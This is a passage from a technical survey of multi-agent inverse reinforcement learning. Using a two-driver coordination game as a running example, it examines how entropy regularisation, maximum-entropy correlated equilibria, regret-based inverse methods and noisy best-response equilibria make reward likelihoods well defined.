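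Entropy also breaks the ties that remain in ordinary zero-sum games. In the game where player 2 can avoid paying by choosing Left, ten recorded Ups had no definite likelihood without entropy. With entropy at λ = 1, player 1 chooses Up with probability 0.456, so the ten Ups have a likelihood of about 0.0004.

Leonardos and colleagues prove uniqueness for networks in which each player uses one policy against all its neighbours and the players' rewards, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always sum to zero. Without entropy, such a network may have a continuum of Nash equilibria with different payoffs. If every player has a positive entropy weight, it has a single logit equilibrium, even when the entropy weights differ between players. If any entropy weight is zero, play can cycle forever. They also show that players who follow a simple learning rule approach the equilibrium exponentially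 fast. They prove this by showing that a distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a rate given by the same sums D, weighted by each player's entropy.

The result extends to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. The last step is a one-shot zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, which fixes the value of reaching each state. Adding those values to the rewards of the step before makes that step a one-shot game with a unique equilibrium too, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) builds a reward-learning method on this uniqueness. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also starts from the unique equilibrium, but estimates the rationality parameter λ along with the rewards. Since the logit formula depends only on λ times the reward, an observer can separate λ from the rewards only by fixing the size of the rewards in some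 other way.

The backward argument also works for two-player Markov games that are not zero-sum, as long as λS stays below 4 in every state at every step. But the relevant totals are then action values, which include future as well as immediate rewards, so the condition may be harder to meet in longer games.

### Claims about general games

Some of the literature claims more than this. In the work that introduced their analysis of feasible rewards, Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy-regularised Markov games because entropy "guarantees" a unique equilibrium, citing a theorem by Leonardos and colleagues. They study general-sum games, but the theorem covers only competitive ones. They also don't state a minimum entropy weight.

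Their own example can be used to test the claim. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters each receive 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Freihaut and Ramponi consider an equilibrium in which the hunters choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. These numbers match the logit formula with rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1, and the equilibrium is indeed the only one at those values. But if both parameters are 4, which corresponds to an entropy weight of 0.25, the game has three. The hunters choose stag with probability 0.028, 0.13 or more than 0.999. The extra equilibria appear when the common λ passes about 3.6. (The general condition guarantees uniqueness only up to λ = 2/3, so it is very cautious here.)

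Yu, Salfity and colleagues do give an exact condition. In their matrix games, the cost of each of player i's actions is an entry of

bᵢ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is player j's policy, bᵢ is a list of fixed costs, and the matrix Cᵢⱼ describes how player j's behaviour affects player i. Stack these matrices into one large matrix C. If zᵀCz is never negative for any vector z, the logit equilibrium is unique at every noise level above zero. This is the condition C + Cᵀ ⪰ 0. Their proof uses a 1965 theorem by Rosen on concave games, but the calculation with D gives the same result: the sum of the D terms equals −λzᵀCz, where z is the difference between the two equilibria, so it cannot be positive.

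For ordinary games, the condition covers nothing beyond the zero-sum case. In an ordinary game, an action's expected cost to a player depends on the other players' policies and not on how often that player uses the action, so every Cᵢᵢ is zero. With two players, reversing the change in one player's policy then reverses the sign of zᵀCz, so zᵀCz can avoid being negative only if it is always zero, which makes the game zero-sum. In the driving game, the condition holds only at θ = 0.

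Meeting the condition beyond zero-sum games requires a penalty for a player's own predictability. The driving game would meet it if each driver lost |θ| times the probability with which it used a side, meaning that it disliked being predictable as much as it cared about matching. Yu and colleagues allow such penalties, and their algorithm projects C back onto the permitted set after every step. In the driving game with positive θ, the projection would halve the reward for matching and add a predictability penalty of θ/2. This is acceptable for their main purpose, designing tolls and subsidies that steer players towards a desired equilibrium. But an observer who wants to know what the drivers care about would get the wrong answer, because the true reward lies outside the set.

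### The soft-Bellman equilibrium

*Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the same idea to games with many steps. Each player moves through its own states, and its actions do not affect anyone else's transitions. The players are linked only through their rewards, which depend linearly on how often every player takes each action in each state. In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, each player follows the soft-optimal policy for the rewards that result from everyone's behaviour.

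Such an equilibrium exists if the matrices for each player's effect on its own reward satisfy Cᵢᵢ ⪯ 0, and it is unique if C + Cᵀ ⪯ 0 also holds. The sign is reversed because C now describes rewards instead of costs. The proof uses visit frequencies as the variables instead of policies because expected reward is concave in the frequencies. As in matrix games, players who gain from coordinating cannot meet the uniqueness condition without a penalty on their own frequencies.

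Chen and colleagues tested the method on two predators and a prey in a 5 × 5 grid, using 100 recorded trajectories of six steps each. At each iteration, the algorithm computes an equilibrium for the current reward parameters, then adjusts them to bring the predicted visit frequencies closer to the recorded ones. A baseline used the same algorithm with all links between the players set to zero. From ten random starting points, the squared error ended below 1 with the links and averaged more than 590 without them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted policies were from the observed ones, was at least a hundred times smaller with the links.

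This is good evidence that rewards should depend on the other players' behaviour, but weaker evidence for the uniqueness condition. The predators were rewarded only when both had the prey within reach, so they had a coordination problem much like the drivers'. Chen and colleagues also do not report whether the fitted links satisfied C + Cᵀ ⪯ 0.

### Very large populations

In a mean-field game, each player responds to the mean field, which is the distribution of an infinite population over states. The players' policies in turn determine that distribution. Adding entropy with any positive weight gives each mean field a unique best response, but the game may still have several equilibria, each with a different mean field. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2020) nevertheless say, in *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, that they add entropy to ensure a unique equilibrium.

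Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much entropy is enough. They start with a mean field, find the best response, compute the mean field that this policy produces, and repeat. If each round brings any two starting points closer together, all of them must end at the same place, so the equilibrium is unique. Leaving aside a technical lower limit, with n actions this is certain when

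1/λ > ½n(n − 1)K_Q K_Ψ

K_Q measures how fast action values change with the mean field, and K_Ψ how fast the mean field changes with the policy. The formula assumes that the entropy bonus favours all actions equally. If the bonus instead rewards staying close to a default policy, the requirement grows with the square of the ratio of that policy's largest action probability to its smallest.

Suppose, for example, that each driver in a population chooses a side of the road and receives θ times the share of the population on the same side. Then K_Q is θ, K_Ψ is 1 and n is 2, so the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique when the entropy weight exceeds θ. The exact threshold is θ/2, as in the two-driver game, because the equation for the share of the population on the left has the same form.

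This argument rarely works without entropy. Cui and Koeppl prove that if players always choose from a finite set of best-response policies, the procedure cannot bring all mean fields closer together unless it takes them all to the same mean field in one step. Their example of multiple equilibria is a herd that may settle on any of several hunting grounds.

### Setting the entropy weight to 1

Much of the work on maximum-entropy IRL fixes the entropy weight at 1. Chen and colleagues, in their mean-field version of adversarial IRL, note that the equilibrium is unique if the weight is large compared with the rewards. They then set the weight to 1 "without loss of generality", since rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the weight, and assume that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium.

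The rescaling is correct, but the condition remains, now as a maximum reward for a given entropy weight instead of a minimum entropy weight for a given reward. With an entropy weight of 1, the driving game has a unique equilibrium only for θ between −2 and 2. This is easy to check for a known reward, but a likelihood search tries many candidate rewards, and some may exceed the limit.

Ten (Left, Left) meetings push the search in that direction. When θ is between −2 and 2, each driver chooses Left with probability one half, so the likelihood is flat and a gradient method that starts there never moves. Outside this range, a computer has to find an equilibrium by guessing the probability of Left and repeatedly updating the guess. At θ = 3, a starting guess slightly above one half leads to a likelihood of 0.23, and one slightly below it leads to 10⁻²³. The starting guess therefore selects the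 equilibrium, perhaps without the observer noticing. If the program always finds the left-hand convention, the likelihood keeps rising with θ, so the search moves further from the range where the equilibrium is unique.

The observer could search only rewards with a unique equilibrium, which sometimes works. Suppose each driver receives 1.1θ when both keep left and θ when both keep right. The equilibrium is unique for θ between about −1.9 and 2.3. Near the upper end, drivers keep left about 87% of the time. Ten meetings on the left then have a likelihood of about 0.06, compared with one in a million at θ = 0, so the observer correctly infers that θ is positive.

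Suppose the ten meetings are all on the right, in a country where that is the less rewarding convention. At θ = 3 drivers have an equilibrium in which they keep right 93% of the time, which gives the record a likelihood of 0.22, but the restricted search excludes θ = 3. Among the rewards that remain, every positive θ makes drivers favour the left. The likelihood is highest at the most negative θ, at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the observer concludes that the drivers prefer to crash. Requiring a unique equilibrium makes the likelihood well defined, but here it also rules out the correct explanation.

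### Uniqueness or accuracy

A large entropy bonus also makes the model a poor approximation of players who respond well to one another. In a logit equilibrium, a player with n actions has a regret of at most (log n)/λ, because entropy is at most log n and its weight is 1/λ. Raising λ therefore brings the players closer to a Nash equilibrium, but it may also bring back the other equilibria.

In zero-sum games the two aims do not conflict, since the equilibrium stays unique however small the bonus. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that the distance between the regularised equilibrium and the original one is bounded by the entropy weight. *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2023) states how small the weight must be: an ε/2-optimal equilibrium of the regularised game is ε-optimal in the original if

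1/λ ≤ (1 − γ)ε / (2(log n₁ + log n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the weight has to be 0.0036 or less. That is a λ of about 280, far above what would keep a unique equilibrium in a driving game with θ = 1, where the limit is 2.

In the driving game, regret does not measure what is lost by requiring a unique equilibrium. Coin-tossing is a Nash equilibrium, so regret is zero at every θ up to the threshold. Yet the drivers match only half the time, and no setting with a single equilibrium lets them match more often, so an observer who requires uniqueness cannot model drivers who coordinate better than that. At θ = 3 and λ = 1, drivers who share a convention match 87% of the time.

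Cui and Koeppl acknowledge that the entropy weight cannot be both very large and very small. They report that in practice they could often reduce it a good deal and their procedure would still converge. This helps someone who needs an approximate equilibrium, but a likelihood requires a unique one, and a procedure may converge from every starting point yet reach different equilibria depending on where it starts. In the mean-field work, Chen and colleagues choose uniqueness over optimality so that each reward gives a definite prediction.

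A condition that did not involve the reward would avoid the problem, since no candidate reward could violate it. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) gives such a condition for players who choose noisily and also guard against risk in what the others do. Each player has one parameter for noise and one for risk aversion. If the product of the two players' four parameters is at least 1, the players can reach an equilibrium by simple learning rules, whatever the rewards are. The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

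## Can maximum entropy pick one equilibrium out of many?

Adding entropy to the players' rewards changes the game, and in a coordination game it leaves a single equilibrium only if the bonus is large enough. Alternatively, the observer can keep the original rewards and equilibrium conditions and assume that the players follow the equilibrium with the highest entropy. This rule needs no rationality parameter λ, but it gives one likelihood per reward only if a single equilibrium has the highest entropy, which is always true for correlated equilibria but not always for Nash equilibria.

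### Correlated equilibria form a convex set

*Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) applies the rule to one-shot games. Each condition for a correlated equilibrium is a linear inequality in the probabilities μ(a) of the joint actions. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria therefore satisfies the inequalities too, so the set of correlated equilibria is convex. By the same mixing argument as for a single agent, every finite game has exactly one maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium.

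Write Gᵢ(b, a) for what player i would gain by playing b instead of its part in the joint action a. The selected equilibrium then has the form

μ(a) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ Σ_b cᵢ(aᵢ, b) Gᵢ(b, a))

where the multipliers c are zero or positive. Joint actions that tempt players to deviate become less probable. For ten players with three actions each, 60 multipliers describe a distribution over 59,049 joint actions. To find them, the algorithm raises a multiplier when the player would gain on average from that switch and lowers it towards zero when the player would lose. The formula gives every joint action a positive probability, which is impossible in some games, for instance when one action is always worse than another. In such cases Ortiz and colleagues let each player gain a tiny amount by deviating.

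In the driving game, it is an equilibrium at every θ for the drivers to choose sides by independent fair coin tosses. All four outcomes are then equally probable, which is the distribution with the most entropy. The maximum-entropy rule therefore always selects this equilibrium, and ten (Left, Left) meetings have a likelihood of (1/4)¹⁰. The likelihood is well defined but is the same at every θ, so the observer learns nothing about θ.

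This flatness comes from the symmetry of the game. Suppose drivers receive 3θ each when both keep left and θ each when both keep right. The uniform distribution is then no longer an equilibrium for positive θ, because a driver told to keep right would expect a higher payoff from keeping left. For that driver to follow the instruction, the outcome where both keep right must be at least three times as probable as either mismatch. The table gives the maximum-entropy equilibrium for each sign of θ.

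| | Both Left | Both Right | Each mismatch | Likelihood of ten (Left, Left) meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **θ > 0** | 0.279 | 0.433 | 0.144 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **θ = 0** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| **θ < 0** | 0.105 | 0.268 | 0.314 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Ten meetings on the left now favour a positive θ over a negative one by about 18,000 to 1. But the observer still learns nothing about the size of θ. This is true in every game, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the equilibrium conditions, and so doesn't change the most random equilibrium. The rule also oddly predicts that drivers meet more often on the side that gives them less reward.

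### Nash equilibria do not

Mixing two Nash equilibria can make the players' choices correlated, as when the traffic light mixes both Left with both Right. Averaging the drivers' policies instead of their joint outcomes keeps their choices independent, but doesn't always produce an equilibrium. For example, if we average always going left with tossing a coin, each driver goes left 75% of the time, and each would do better by always going left.

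When the set of Nash equilibria is not convex, two equilibria can tie for the highest entropy. Suppose two drivers receive 1 each if both keep left and nothing otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because a driver who then switches alone still receives nothing. These are the only equilibria, and both have zero entropy, so maximizing entropy does not single one out.

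A small change to the payoffs breaks this tie but doesn't make the rule more believable. If each driver gets 0.01 instead of 0 when both go right, a third equilibrium appears in which each driver goes left about 1% of the time. The rule selects this equilibrium because it is the most random of the three, although each driver's expected payoff is then about a hundredth of what it would be if both went left.

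Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) base their theory in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* on this kind of selection. Their method trains one policy per player to imitate recorded players. To connect it to IRL, they define the solution of a Markov game as the Nash equilibrium with the highest causal entropy. For a single agent, they justify this kind of definition by noting that optimal policies form a convex set. For games, they acknowledge in a footnote that the set of Nash equilibria is not always convex, and they assume that the solution is unique. Their main theorem, which describes the policies that result from learning rewards and then solving the game, depends on this assumption.

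Their formula also does not quite match their definition. In a one-shot game, it minimises the players' total regret minus their entropy, so the solution can include some regret if that makes play more random. It therefore need not be an exact Nash equilibrium.

Song and colleagues' practical algorithm avoids both problems by removing the entropy terms and training each policy until a discriminator cannot distinguish its behaviour from the recordings. Imitators trained on ten (Left, Left) meetings would learn to keep left without anyone solving for an equilibrium. The missing proof therefore matters little for copying behaviour, but it does matter to an observer who wants to use the most random Nash equilibrium to model how likely the recordings were.

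### Games with many steps

*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) extends selection by entropy to sequences of decisions. A player's gain from deviating at one step depends on what everyone does later, so the equilibrium conditions multiply present probabilities by future ones and are no longer linear. Treating each whole sequence of joint actions as a single variable makes them linear again, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of steps.

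A faster algorithm works backwards from the last step, where every state is a one-shot game with exactly one maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. Solving that game gives each player's expected return and the entropy from that state onward. At the step before, the algorithm adds those returns to the immediate rewards and finds the correlated equilibrium that maximises present entropy plus expected future entropy. The future entropy term is linear in the present probabilities, so the sum is strictly concave and each state again has only one solution.

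The method requires a finite number of steps, known rewards and known transition probabilities. The players' choices at each step may depend only on the current state and the time. The selection must also hold from every state onwards, including states the players never reach.

An example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose driver 1 can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or go out and play the driving game with θ = 1. The most random equilibrium on the road is worth 0.5, so driver 1 stays at home and the total entropy is zero. If the players could instead follow a less random equilibrium on the road, in which they match 60% of the time, going out would also be worth 0.6. Driver 1 could then randomise between staying and going, and the total entropy would be higher. Maximising total entropy alone would therefore select a different equilibrium from the one the backward algorithm finds.

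To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues generated 100 random Markov games with three players, two states and two actions per player. For each game they computed the most random equilibrium and six others, each chosen by a different rule, such as maximising the players' total return or minimising one player's return. They then used each equilibrium to predict the first joint action under the others. The most random equilibrium had an average log-loss of 1.97 bits, compared with 2.52 to 2.83 for the other six. Guessing uniformly among the eight joint actions would give 3 bits. Most of the other six gave zero probability to some joint actions that occurred, and the researchers left these infinite losses out of the averages. With four players the gap widened, to 3.48 bits against 4.18 to 5.93.

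This is good evidence that the rule gives a safe guess when nobody knows how the players choose. But the behavior being predicted came from computed equilibria, not from people, and the forecaster knew the players' rewards. Ziebart and colleagues left unknown rewards for future work.

### Regret as a substitute for known rewards

An observer who does not know the rewards cannot write down the equilibrium conditions. In 2011, Waugh and colleagues proposed replacing these conditions in one-shot games with limits on regret that the observer can calculate from the recorded behaviour. They developed the method further in a later version of the paper.

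Player i's reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ·φᵢ(a). For a deviation f, such as switching from Left to Right, the regret features are the changes it would make to φᵢ:

ρ_f(a) = φᵢ(f(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − φᵢ(a)

The player's regret for not having used f is θ·ρ_f(a). The observer can average ρ_f over the record without knowing θ. For a joint distribution μ, ρ_f(μ) denotes the average of ρ_f under μ.

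In the driving game, suppose the only feature is whether the drivers choose the same side. Each driver can deviate by switching from Left to Right or from Right to Left, which gives four deviations. After ten (Left, Left) meetings, the average regret feature is −1 for either driver's switch from Left to Right, because the switch would have turned every match into a crash. It is 0 for the switches from Right to Left, because neither driver ever chose Right.

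Waugh and colleagues assume that players prefer joint behaviour with less regret, where the regret of a joint behaviour is that of its most tempting deviation. A prediction μ̂ is strongly rational if it has no more regret than the recorded behaviour μ̃ under *every* possible set of reward weights:

max over f of θ·ρ_f(μ̂) ≤ max over g of θ·ρ_g(μ̃), for every θ

This requirement is demanding, but an observer who knows nothing about θ has a reason to impose it. Players would prefer their real behaviour to the predicted one exactly when the prediction fails the test for their θ, so a prediction that passes for every θ rules this out. If the recorded behaviour was within ε of a correlated equilibrium under the true rewards, such a prediction is too.

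The requirement covers infinitely many values of θ, but it has a finite equivalent. Think of each ρ_g(μ̃) as a point in feature space. If no direction θ exists in which ρ_f(μ̂) lies further out than all of these points, then ρ_f(μ̂) must lie among them, as a weighted average. A prediction is therefore strongly rational exactly when, for every deviation f, there are weights η_f(g) that are non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy

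ρ_f(μ̂) = Σ_g η_f(g) ρ_g(μ̃)

These conditions are linear in μ̂ and η, so the predictions that satisfy them form a convex set with flat sides, which Waugh and colleagues call the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. It always contains the recorded behaviour.

For ten meetings on the left, the recorded points are −1 and 0, so each predicted regret feature has to lie between them. The lower limit always holds. The upper limit requires each matched outcome to be at least as probable as each mismatched one, which is exactly the condition for a correlated equilibrium with positive θ. We can therefore rule out drivers who mostly crash without assuming the sign of θ.

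### Choosing a prediction from the polytope

Many predictions usually remain, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. Because the polytope is convex, there is only one. Lagrange multipliers give it an exponential form much like the one that Ortiz and colleagues found:

μ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f β_f·ρ_f(a)) / Z(β)

Each deviation f has its own vector of multipliers β_f, with one entry per feature. The vectors can be read as candidate reward weights, and outcomes with high regret under them become improbable. The best multipliers minimise the dual function

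Σ_f [max over g of β_f·ρ_g(μ̃)] + log Z(β)

which is convex. At each step, the algorithm does the following for every deviation f:

1. It finds the deviation g that the recorded players would most regret not having made if their reward weights were β_f.
2. It computes the predicted distribution μ̂ from the current multipliers.
3. It moves β_f a small step in the direction ρ_f(μ̂) − ρ_g(μ̃).

Step 2 sums over every joint action, so it takes a lot of computation with many players unless each player's reward depends on only a few others. The 2011 version also allows small violations of the constraints, then takes a weighted average of the vectors β_f to get a single estimate of the reward weights.

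The method needs few observations because it uses the record only through the regret features. With n deviations and K features, Waugh and colleagues prove in the 2011 version that

M ≥ (2/ε²) log(2nK/δ)

observations are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to keep the recorded regret under any θ from exceeding the true regret by more than εΔ‖θ‖₁. Here Δ is the largest possible regret feature and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For seven drivers with four routes and four features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 1,900 observations, although there are 16,384 possible outcomes. With fourteen drivers there are about 268 million outcomes, yet the bound rises by only about 140 observations. (The later version gives a bound four times smaller, which holds if Δ is the whole distance between the lowest and highest regret features.)

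However, accurate regrets do not guarantee an accurate prediction. In the driving game, the uniform distribution makes all four regret features 0, so it lies in the polytope. It also has the highest entropy, so the method predicts it. The dual function is lowest when every β is zero, so the estimated weight on matching is also zero. After ten meetings without a crash, the method still predicts a crash half the time, and observing a thousand more meetings on the left would not change this.

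### Adding what the players achieved

Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that strong rationality implies that players "have no preference on which correlated equilibrium is selected". If the recorded players had settled on an equilibrium with a high total reward, nothing in the method would favour that equilibrium.

They suggest adding a requirement that the prediction match each player's average features, as in single-agent maximum-entropy IRL, so that it also matches each player's expected reward. The new constraints are linear, so the maximum-entropy prediction is still unique.

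In the driving game, the average match in the record is 1, so the prediction can't include any crashes. The most random distribution without crashes is half (Left, Left) and half (Right, Right). Ten meetings on the left then have a likelihood of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, a thousand times higher than before. The multiplier on matching is now positive and grows without limit because no one crashed, so the method correctly infers that the drivers want to match. But it still predicts that they drive on the right half the time.

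The observer could fix this by adding a second feature, whether a driver keeps left. Matching its average forces every predicted meeting to be (Left, Left). But features are supposed to describe what players care about, so the learned weights would represent a convention as a preference for driving on the left. Using those weights to predict driving in France would give the wrong answer.

### Drivers and hotel chains

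The first test by Waugh and colleagues was a simulated rush hour. Seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, and the features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The drivers' rewards depended mainly on time and slightly on fuel. The researchers sampled the demonstrations from a correlated equilibrium that came close to maximising the drivers' total reward. They compared their method with counting how often each outcome occurred, a logistic regression on the outcomes' features, and single-agent maximum-entropy IRL applied to each driver separately.

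With few observations, the regret method predicted best, and it came close to its best performance after 16. Counting overtook it after about 10,000. Waugh and colleagues explain that their method could not learn the behaviour exactly, because drivers who maximise their total reward do care which equilibrium they follow.

They then changed the game and used the methods to predict the new behaviour. Counting is no use here, because counts from the original game don't apply to the new one. The table gives the average log-loss (lower is better).

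| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Regret method |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The true behaviour would have scored about 2.7, and a uniform guess about 6.8. A uniform guess among 16,384 outcomes would normally score 14 bits, so these figures are best compared only with one another. The regret method did better in all four games, even though its assumption about the drivers was false.

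The later version of the paper adds a test on real firms. It covers six chains of mid-priced hotels in 40 Texas counties over fifteen years, with 2,205 quarterly observations from tax records. Each chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, so each quarter had 729 possible outcomes. In more than 80% of quarters no chain acted, and in about 17% exactly one did. The features described each county's population, economy and building regulations, and the researchers divided these features among the chains in proportion to the number of hotels each owned.

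For this test they used the version that matches average features as well as regrets. They measured how much each method reduced log-loss relative to a baseline that ignored the features and counted outcomes.

| | All quarters | Quarters in which a chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| **Single-agent maximum-entropy IRL** | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| **Regret method** | 6.3% | 6.3% |

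All three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act. The regret method was better at predicting which chain would act, and the chains' effects on one another should matter most for that prediction.

The modest improvement is evidence that regret carries information that the reward features alone do not. It is much weaker evidence for entropy as a selection rule, because the model also had a separate adjustable term for each of the 729 outcomes and could learn directly from the data which outcomes were common. A driving model with such a term for (Left, Left) would learn the convention the same way. Nobody knows the chains' true preferences, so the test also cannot show whether the learned weights were right.

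### A cautious forecast or a description of players?

As in the single-agent case, there is a good argument for using maximum entropy to forecast behaviour. If the true behaviour could be anything strongly rational, the most random member of the polytope has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any prediction. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the same guarantee for known rewards with a version of the game of chicken. Of the four correlated equilibria they list, only the most random one gives any probability to a collision. A forecaster who predicted one of the other three would have infinite log-loss if the drivers followed the most random equilibrium.

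The caution leads to a higher loss when the record contains information that the constraints don't use. In the driving game, the uniform forecast always has a loss of 1.386 per meeting, in natural logarithms. A forecaster who counts outcomes, starting with one imaginary observation of each, would give (Left, Left) a probability of 11/14 after ten meetings on the left. If the drivers continue to keep left, that forecaster's loss at the next meeting is 0.24.

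The case for maximum entropy as a description of how people coordinate is weaker. Ortiz and colleagues hoped it might show which equilibrium players reach when they learn from experience. But in their preliminary experiments, players who followed simple regret-reducing rules did not seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium, let alone the most random one. They also found that in many textbook games the most random correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and that it can give players lower payoffs than the best correlated equilibrium, as in the driving game.

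The maximum-entropy equilibrium describes players better when they want to be hard to predict. Ortiz and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium, no player can make its actions less predictable to the others by proposing a different correlated equilibrium that leaves the others' joint behaviour unchanged. This could suit opponents who are hiding their plans, but not drivers on a narrow road, who want to be predictable.

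An observer who uses the most random equilibrium as a likelihood for inferring rewards has to believe that players with reward θ actually follow it, not just that it is a safe forecast. In the game where matching on Left has three times the reward of matching on Right, ten meetings where both drivers choose Right favour a positive θ over a negative one by about 120 to 1. That figure assumes that drivers who want to match would still mismatch at 29% of their meetings. If they actually follow a convention, the observer still infers the correct sign of θ but gets the wrong odds.

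## Can a likelihood be built from players' noisy responses to one another?

In the model of Yu and colleagues, players revise their actions in turn, each responding noisily to what the others are currently doing. The long-run frequencies of the joint actions serve as the joint policy, which Yu and colleagues call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). Once the order of revision is fixed, each reward produces only one such policy and therefore one likelihood, whereas an observer who starts from equilibrium conditions may still need a selection rule.

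### Revising in turn

In a one-shot game, the process can start from any joint action. One player at a time then replaces its action with a new one, drawn with probability

P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) = exp(λrᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(λrᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ))

where a₋ᵢ is what the other players are doing at that moment. Every action has a positive probability, so one round of revisions can lead from any joint action to any other. With finitely many joint actions, such a process forgets where it started and settles into a single stationary distribution, meaning one that further revisions leave unchanged.

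In the driving game at λ = 1, a driver who revises picks the other driver's current side with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which is 0.953 at θ = 3. In the long run, the drivers therefore choose the same side 95.3% of the time. Left and Right are interchangeable, so (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) each have probability 0.476, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.024.

There is a general formula behind these numbers. In a one-shot potential game with potential Φ(a), the stationary distribution is

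μ(a) = exp(λΦ(a)) / Z

This is the maximum-entropy formula for a single agent who controls all the players at once. The distribution it gives maximises λ times the expected potential plus the entropy of the joint action, over all joint distributions. When the drivers' policies had to be independent, this sum had two peaks of height 3.12 at θ = 3. Allowing correlated choices makes it strictly concave, with a single peak of height 3.74.

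### Actions or policies

Each player in a logit equilibrium responds to the others' *policies*, averaging over all the actions they might take, whereas each player in an LSBRE responds to the others' current *actions*. The table shows how much this difference matters at θ = 3 and λ = 1.

| | Both Left | Both Right | Each mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit equilibrium, left convention** | 0.864 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
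| **Logit equilibrium, right convention** | 0.005 | 0.864 | 0.066 |
| **Logit equilibrium, coin tosses** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **LSBRE** | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 |

The distinction is easy to miss. For example, *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Yu and colleagues a formula that averages over the other players' policies, which is the logit condition.

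LSBRE suits players who can watch each other and adjust before the choice counts, such as two drivers edging to one side as they approach each other. It is harder to justify when the players move simultaneously. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player who can't see the others' current actions can't respond to them and has to rely on a belief about them.

LSBRE also cannot represent a settled convention. By symmetry, neither side of the road can have a probability above one half, however large θ is. Yet the process produces long spells on one side. Drivers who revise alternately switch sides on average once every 1 + e^θ revisions, or about every 21 revisions at θ = 3 and every 22,000 at θ = 10. Ten consecutive meetings could easily fall within one spell, but the likelihood treats them as independent draws from the long-run distribution.

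In the driving game, this does not distort the inferred reward. Ten meetings that all end in (Left, Left) have a likelihood of about 0.0006 at θ = 3 and about 0.000001 at θ = 0, so the observer correctly concludes that θ is positive. The likelihood can never exceed (1/2)¹⁰, but that factor is the same at every θ.

It does do harm if the two conventions have different payoffs, as in the game where each driver gets 3θ if both choose Left and θ if both choose Right. At θ = 1, LSBRE gives (Left, Left) a probability of 0.81 and (Right, Right) only 0.11. This is more believable than the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, which favoured the worse side. But suppose that all ten recorded meetings are on the right. Raising θ makes (Left, Left) more probable faster than (Right, Right), and lowering θ makes mismatches more probable, so the likelihood peaks at θ = 0. The observer wrongly concludes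 that the drivers do not care whether they crash, even though they never did. LSBRE contains its own selection rule, and the inference goes wrong when the players have settled on a different convention from the one that rule favours.

### Games with many steps

For a Markov game with T steps, Yu and colleagues work backwards. At the last step, every state is a one-shot game with the players' immediate rewards, and the revision process gives a joint policy for each state. At earlier steps, the action value

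Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) [Hᵢ(s′) + V̄ᵢ(s′)]

takes the place of the reward in the response formula. Here V̄ᵢ(s′) is player i's average action value at the next step under the joint policy already found there, and Hᵢ(s′) is the entropy of player i's own action. The players revise again, now using these values, and the calculation moves back one step. Each state at each time has one stationary distribution, so the whole game has one LSBRE for a given procedure of revision.

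### Replacing the joint likelihood

The stationary distribution exists but usually has no simple formula, and even where it has one, the normalising constant Z sums over every joint action, which means 59,049 terms for ten players with three actions each. Yu and colleagues therefore use the pseudolikelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag proposed in 1975. It multiplies each player's probability of its recorded action, given the others' recorded actions:

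PL(θ) = Π over meetings Π over players P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ; θ)

Each factor needs a sum over only one player's actions, so a meeting of the ten players needs 30 terms.

Take ten meetings in the driving game, nine of them matches, and write σ for e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The two functions are

joint likelihood = (σ/2)⁹ × (1 − σ)/2

pseudolikelihood = [σ⁹(1 − σ)]²

The joint likelihood and the pseudolikelihood both peak at θ = ln 9, or about 2.2, where σ = 0.9. Their values there are about 0.00004 and 0.0015, respectively. The peak's location gives the estimate, and its sharpness determines the uncertainty. The pseudolikelihood uses every meeting twice, once for each driver, so its peak is too sharp. A standard error computed directly from its curvature is 0.75, compared with 1.05 for the joint likelihood.

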